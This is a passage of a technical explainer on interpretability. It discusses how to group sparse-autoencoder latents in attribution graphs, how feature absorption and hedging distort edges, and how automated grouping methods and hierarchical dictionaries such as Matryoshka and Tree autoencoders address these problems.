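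### Edges between groups of latents

Ameisen and colleagues call a group of latents that play the same role on a prompt a supernode. They compute the edge from a source group S to a target group T as

edge(S→T) = Σₜ e(t) × (Σₛ A′(s→t)) / Σₜ e(t)

where s runs over the members of S, t runs over the members of T, and A′(s→t) is the edge between two members. The inner sum adds up everything that one target latent receives from the source group. The outer sum averages these totals over the target group. The weight e(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own group, so a latent that gets most of its input from fellow members counts for little.

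In the two-latent example, the general latent sends 1 − δ to the later unit t and the subcase latent sends δ. Grouping the two gives a single edge to t of 1 for every δ, which recombines the credit that absorption split between them. Signs matter when some members of a group oppose others. In the earlier case where the two latents send 1 and 0.5 and an error node sends −0.5, a group of all three has a signed total of 1, while adding absolute values would give 2.

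Edges into the group are harder to repair. Source s₁ carries the first letter and source s₂ carries the word's identity, but t depends only on the first letter. At δ = 0.5, s₁ sends 1 to the general latent and nothing to the subcase latent, while s₂ sends −0.5 to the general latent and 1 to the subcase latent. The two latents are in the same layer, so neither feeds the other and both have a weight of 1. The table compares three ways of combining these edges.

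| Edges into the group | From s₁ | From s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True effect on t | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the signed edges | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average of the absolute shares | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Signed edges weighted by what each latent passes to t | 1 | 0 |

With absolute shares, the false source still has two thirds of the influence, as it did before grouping. Averaging signed edges reduces its influence without removing it. The last method gives the right answer because it follows each signal through the group, multiplying the general latent's inputs by 1 and the subcase latent's by 0.5.

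However, those multipliers depend on the target. They would be 0 and 1 for a later unit that reads the word's identity instead of its first letter, and the correct inputs would be 0 from s₁ and 1 from s₂. No single pair of incoming edges is right for both targets. A researcher can therefore use a group to add up what overlapping latents send to a particular target, but should trace the sources of that signal through the individual latents.

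### Choosing the members

Ameisen and colleagues describe grouping as somewhat subjective. They group latents that fire in similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering latents automatically by decoder vectors or by the graph's edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

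A group can include a latent that responds mainly to something other than what the group's label describes. For example, the "Michael Jordan" group contains a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues include such latents if they have something relevant to the prompt in common with the rest of the group. This is reasonable for explaining one answer, but the label may not describe the group's members on other prompts.

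Merging a subcase with its general feature can also erase a step of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition latents from text examples alone, they mistook a "6 + 9" latent for one that represents any sum ending in 5. Grouping by those labels would have put the lookup and its result in the same node and removed the edge between them, which carries new information, as the argument about addition showed.

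Groups of different sizes are harder to compare. In the acronym example, the "say D_" group has six latents and "say _A" has one. Ameisen and colleagues say that reversing "say _A" had little effect partly because of this difference and partly because "say _A" acts mostly through a later group. Suppose each of the seven latents contributes 0.2 to the same linear target. Reversing the six in "say D_" would change the target by 2.4, while reversing the one in "say _A" would change it by 0.4. The single latent would need a steering factor of −11 to match the group, even though it contributes as much as each of the other six.

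A weak group effect may therefore mean that the feature matters little, that the dictionary represents it with a single latent, or that pruning removed most of the group's members. Dividing the effect by the group's total edge to the target would make the comparison fairer, but it would not recover the pruned members.

### Letting a language model read the labels

Manual grouping is slow, taking one to two researcher-hours per graph according to an estimate cited in Patel, Zhang and Hu's ICML workshop paper, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). Their pipeline instead uses GPT-5 mini to describe each latent from five text examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then groups the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches, and reviews the result. Processing a small graph costs about 5 cents.

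They tested the pipeline on 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which Gemma-2-2B needs an intermediate step such as Texas. It found a group for that step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable latent that the pipeline missed, and in the third, the pruned graph had none.

Patel and colleagues also compared the pipeline's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a model was given a group's description and ten latent descriptions, and had to pick the latent that belonged to the group. It chose correctly 93.4% of the time for the pipeline's groups and 66.6% for the human ones. In another test, which used text examples instead of latent descriptions, the scores were 83.2% and 81.8%. The second test is probably fairer, because the pipeline forms its groups by reading latent descriptions, which gives it an advantage in the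 first.

For overlapping latents, the pipeline's instructions matter more than these scores. They tell the model not to blindly merge a broad category with a narrower subtype, and to preserve the more specific group. This keeps "Texas" separate from "nearby states", but it could also separate "short" from "starts with S" when both carry the same first-letter signal. The pipeline can't check for this because it doesn't use edges, layers or token positions. On arithmetic prompts it had the opposite problem, and its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

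### Grouping by function

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units by what they do instead of by their labels. For each unit, they measure how much of its activation traces back to each input token and how much it contributes to each candidate output. For each prompt where two units both appear, they compute the cosine similarity between the units' input measurements and between their output measurements. They set negative similarities to zero and take the harmonic mean of the two, so a pair scores well only if both its inputs and its outputs match. The final score is the average over those prompts.

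The experiments used individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on the state-capitals task. In the groups produced by standard clustering methods, between 10% and 23% of neuron pairs pushed every measured output in opposite directions, compared with at most 0.1% for the main version of ADAG. This is a serious problem if a researcher plans to steer or sum a group, because strong members can cancel each other and make the group look unimportant.

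Applied to a partly absorbed pair, this method would probably group the two latents, because both respond to the token "short" and both promote S. But it would also accept a latent that had memorised the word's spelling, since that latent has the same input and output. In the earlier example with a memorised contribution, the group would correctly send 1.4 to t but hide that 0.4 of it depends on the specific word.

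Under full absorption, the general latent and the subcase latent never fire on the same prompt, and ADAG gives a similarity of zero to units that never appear together. Clean splits have the same problem. Such latents could still end up in one group if both resemble a third, but there would be no direct evidence that they share a role. Comparing labels or decoder directions could connect them, at the risk of the false merges described above.

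### Testing groups by changing the answer

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups latents by how they respond to additional prompts. A language model writes four or five short variations on the original prompt, and the pipeline records where each latent fires most strongly. For example, a latent that always peaks on "Texas" represents Texas, while one that peaks on whatever word precedes "Austin" may promote Austin as the next word. Fixed rules use these patterns to assign each latent a role and a name, and latents that share both form a group.

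The naming rule names a latent after the word that activates it most, so a general "US states" latent that responds to several related words could be named "Texas" and confused with a latent for Texas alone. Researchers can still use the rules to check why a latent received its name.

On the Dallas prompt, the pipeline placed 458 of 1,182 latents in eight groups. These groups carried about 53% of the influence from the input to the output, compared with 30% for a human version with 21 latents in five groups. The automatic version explained more of the graph but used about 22 times as many latents.

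An earlier account of the method, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* (2025), relied on graph scores and consistency across prompts. The 2026 paper added causal tests. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model give the capital of Texas when asked about another state, by suppressing the groups for the original state and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic Texas groups and for 38 with the human ones. Random latents matched for number and layer never worked, and the most influential latents, chosen regardless of meaning, worked for at most six states.

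The automatic and human groups performed about equally well, and both depended on more than the number or influence of their latents. Only the Texas groups differed in this comparison, because no one had labelled the other 49 graphs by hand. The wider tests used automatic groups throughout:

| Question | Swaps that worked with labelled groups | With random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a place | 72.8% | 0.7% |
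| Author of the book with a given character | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures are best-case results, because for each swap Birardi and Paulo tried every combination of three kinds of group (the clue, the intermediate step and the answer) and searched for a steering strength that worked. They also gave the random controls several attempts and a search over strengths, so extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

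Steering only the intermediate and answer groups succeeded 14 to 33 percentage points more often than steering all three kinds. This may be because groups along a chain already pass on one another's effects, so amplifying every step steers the model too strongly. Birardi and Paulo did not test this explanation.

Random latents also suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did in three of the four tasks. A fall in the correct answer's probability is therefore weak evidence that a group's label is right. Patel and colleagues found that suppressing the intermediate group lowered this probability and amplifying the group raised it. The increase is more informative because random damage is less likely to produce it.

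Both pipelines can thus produce groups of latents that affect the model's answer. Their tests don't show whether the latents in a group make one shared contribution or several separate ones. Testing that would require ablating the latents separately and together.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder changes training to encourage general latents to keep firing. It contains several nested dictionaries. The smallest might consist of the first 2,000 latents, the next of the first 8,000, and the largest of all of them. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the training loss adds up their errors.

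The two-latent construction shows why this discourages absorption. Put the general latent in the inner dictionary and the subcase latent only in the outer one. On "short", whose activation is f₁ + f₂, the inner dictionary can write only (1 − δ)f₁. Its squared error is

δ² + 1.

The 1 is the missing f₂, which the inner dictionary cannot represent, and δ² is the penalty for weakening the general latent. The outer dictionary still reconstructs the activation perfectly for every δ. With the same L1 penalty as before, the part of the expected loss that depends on δ is

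p₁₁(δ² − λδ),

which is smallest at δ = λ/2. If λ is 0.1, absorption falls from 1 in the ordinary autoencoder to 0.05. It doesn't disappear, because a very small amount of absorption saves more in sparsity than it costs in reconstruction.

The protection also depends on which dictionary each latent belongs to. If the general latent and the subcase latent are both in the inner dictionary, they can divide the signal without increasing either error, and the original pressure towards absorption returns. A general feature is safest if its latent is in a smaller dictionary than the latents for its subcases. Because a small dictionary benefits most from frequent features, training encourages this arrangement but doesn't guarantee it.

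Matryoshka autoencoders had the best absorption scores of the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared. The researchers report margins of 30–40% for hierarchical designs on their clearest measures, which include absorption. However, the Matryoshka design was worse at reconstruction. With fewer than 100 latents active per token, it ranked fifth of the seven at preserving the language model's predictions, behind BatchTopK, TopK and two others. These differences mostly disappeared between 100 and 500 active latents, but above 200 the Matryoshka design often lost its lead on the other tests.

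When reconstruction is poorer, more of the influence in an attribution graph comes from error nodes. A researcher may therefore get a more reliable "starts with S" node but a graph that explains less of the answer.

Two other tests are more relevant to circuits. In one, a classifier meant to identify a person's profession has learned to rely on gender, and the researcher ablates a few latents to remove the gender information. Matryoshka dictionaries generally improved at this as they grew, while most other designs got worse. This suggests that Matryoshka dictionaries keep more of a concept within a small set of latents. However, the test applies a classifier to the autoencoder's output and doesn't involve the later layers of the language model. The advantage also didn't appear in the smaller model, Pythia-160M.

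The other test does measure the language model's behaviour. It transfers selected latent values from one city to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Matryoshka dictionaries scored best here too. This is evidence that their latents work better for changing one fact at a time, though it provides little information about the edges between latents.

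### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Training a small dictionary to reconstruct its input on its own can lead it to mix correlated features together, because this lowers its average error when it has too few latents for all the features. *Feature Hedging* named this problem.

Suppose that an inner dictionary has a single latent, the general feature occurs on 25% of inputs, and the subcase occurs on 5%, always together with the general feature. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the best single latent writes in the direction f₁ + 0.24f₂, with an average squared error of 0.038. A latent that writes pure f₁ has an error of 0.05 because it leaves out f₂ whenever the subcase occurs. The mixed direction reconstructs "short" better, but it is slightly wrong on words with only the general feature, such as "snake" and "sister".

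Adding the outer dictionary's error to the loss reduces the mixing, since the outer dictionary has a separate latent for f₂ and having f₂ in "snake" as well doesn't reduce its error. With equal weights on the two errors, the general latent's direction becomes f₁ + 0.12f₂. The table shows the effect of giving the inner error less or more weight. The absorption column uses λ = 0.1, and the calculations for mixing and absorption each ignore the other effect.

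| Weight on the inner error | Absorption strength δ | Amount of f₂ mixed into the general latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

A stronger inner objective protects the general latent from absorption but contaminates it with the subcase. With equal weights, the general latent fires too strongly on "short" and sends 1.11 to t in the circuit. The subcase latent's edge to t is −0.11, which cancels the excess. The total is still 1, but the word "short" now appears to inhibit the answer S slightly. Absorption produces the opposite error, making the subcase latent appear to promote S.

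### Giving each latent a parent

Matryoshka training does not record which latents belong together. To find parent-child pairs afterwards, researchers often look for a latent that is active whenever another one is. *Tree SAE* shows that this test can pair unrelated latents. One latent that fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was also active, though weakly, whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Another latent fired on about 20% of all tokens, which made it look like the parent of many unrelated latents.

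*Tree SAE* therefore adds a second condition, that the decoder vectors of both parent and child must point towards the child concept's direction in the model, which a probe estimates. It also builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Latents sit in two or four levels, and each one below the top has a single parent. A child can fire only if its parent is active:

child's final activation = child's own activation if the parent is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

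Each level, together with those above it, has to reconstruct the activation, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. During training, the algorithm moves unused children to parents that occur often or leave large errors, because another child is more likely to be useful there.

The gate prevents full absorption between a child and its parent, because a parent that is off would switch off the child too, but it still allows partial absorption. At δ = 0.9, the general latent fires at only 0.1, which is enough to open the gate. The direction test also misses this case. If the child concept's direction is f₁ + f₂, the general latent's cosine similarity with it is 0.71 for every δ, and the subcase latent's is at least as high. Keeping the parent's activation high therefore depends on the reconstruction loss.

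Limiting each latent to a single parent is also restrictive for language. "Short" starts with S, is an adjective and has five letters. If the parent of the "short" latent is the first-letter latent, the gate does nothing to stop the "short" latent from absorbing the other two features.

In tests on GPT-2 small, with 24,000 latents and about 32 to 80 active per token, Tree and Matryoshka autoencoders had similar absorption scores, both clearly better than a TopK autoencoder's. The Tree autoencoder also reconstructed activations better than either of the others, so lower absorption need not mean poorer reconstruction. Its main drawback was a large number of latents that never fire, which *Tree SAE* attributes to the rigid structure.

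A third design, the matching pursuit autoencoder, chooses latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. *Tree SAE* reports that this design recovered a hierarchy in artificial data that a Matryoshka autoencoder could not fully reconstruct. In GPT-2, however, it had worse absorption and splitting scores than the TopK autoencoder, despite having the best reconstruction of all. The two-latent example suggests a possible reason. On "short", a latent that has fully absorbed the first letter matches the activation f₁ + f₂ exactly, so the search picks it first, which leaves nothing for the general latent to explain.

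### Breaking latents into smaller parts

A meta-autoencoder is a second dictionary trained on the decoder vectors of the original, without changing the original. It breaks each latent into simpler directions, much as the original dictionary breaks each activation into latents. Ameisen and colleagues mention this as a way to unify related latents after training.

In the ideal case, a second dictionary with one unit for f₁ and one for f₂ would undo absorption by showing that both latents contain the first-letter direction. Their shares of it add up to 1 on "short", so a graph with these smaller units as nodes would give the first letter full credit. Unlike grouping, this separates the shared part of the "short" latent from the part specific to the word.

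The real "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B would be a difficult case. Its cosine similarity with the first-letter direction is 0.12, so that direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the decoder vector's squared length. A meta-autoencoder trained on decoder vectors with a limit on the number of active units could drop this component with almost no increase in reconstruction error, even though the model's answer depends on it.

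The second dictionary is subject to the same pressures as the first. If many word latents contain the same combination of a first letter and another feature, representing that combination with one unit would be sparser than using two.

### When both latents fire

If these methods succeed completely, the general latent fires on every S-word, including "short", where the "short" latent also fires. The graph then has two active nodes with overlapping meanings where full absorption would have left one. The table shows what each node sends to unit t, which responds only to the first letter.

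| Dictionary | General latent → t | Subcase latent → t |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption | Not active | 1 |
| Partial absorption, δ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hedging, with equal weights | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| No absorption or hedging | 1 | 0 |

The total is 1 in every row, but the labels match the edges only in the last. A "short" latent may still appear in the graph because it affects something else, such as the model's choice of a synonym. A reader who counts it as a second reason for the answer S would be double counting, even though the dictionary and the edge values are correct. If the latent has an edge to t, that edge now represents an additional contribution from the word itself, such as a memorised spelling. A clean dictionary doesn't stop people from counting nodes, but it lets them tell from the edges how many contributions there are.

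Tree autoencoders make such pairs unavoidable, because every active child has an active parent. Dorrell's analysis predicts that strictly nested pairs are rare in ordinary dictionaries. The gate also complicates ablation. If a researcher sets the "starts with S" latent to zero and keeps the other latents at their old values, the activation loses f₁ and keeps f₂. If the researcher then reapplies the gate, the "short" latent also switches off and the activation loses both. The second procedure follows the dictionary's rules, but it assigns the "short" latent's effect to its parent. An attribution graph with linear edges would not show this dependence, since parent and child are in the same layer of the language model.

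The main evaluations of hierarchical dictionaries do not show how much the dictionaries improve circuits. The eight metrics of Karvonen and colleagues and the main comparisons in *Tree SAE* cover reconstruction, interpretability and the separation of concepts, but not the faithfulness, size or reuse of circuits. A direct comparison would run the same model and prompts with an ordinary and a hierarchical dictionary, matched for reconstruction error and number of active latents. On the first-letter task, the hierarchical dictionary should produce circuits that share a letter latent across more words. Individual graphs might not be smaller, since they would now include a latent that used to be missing.
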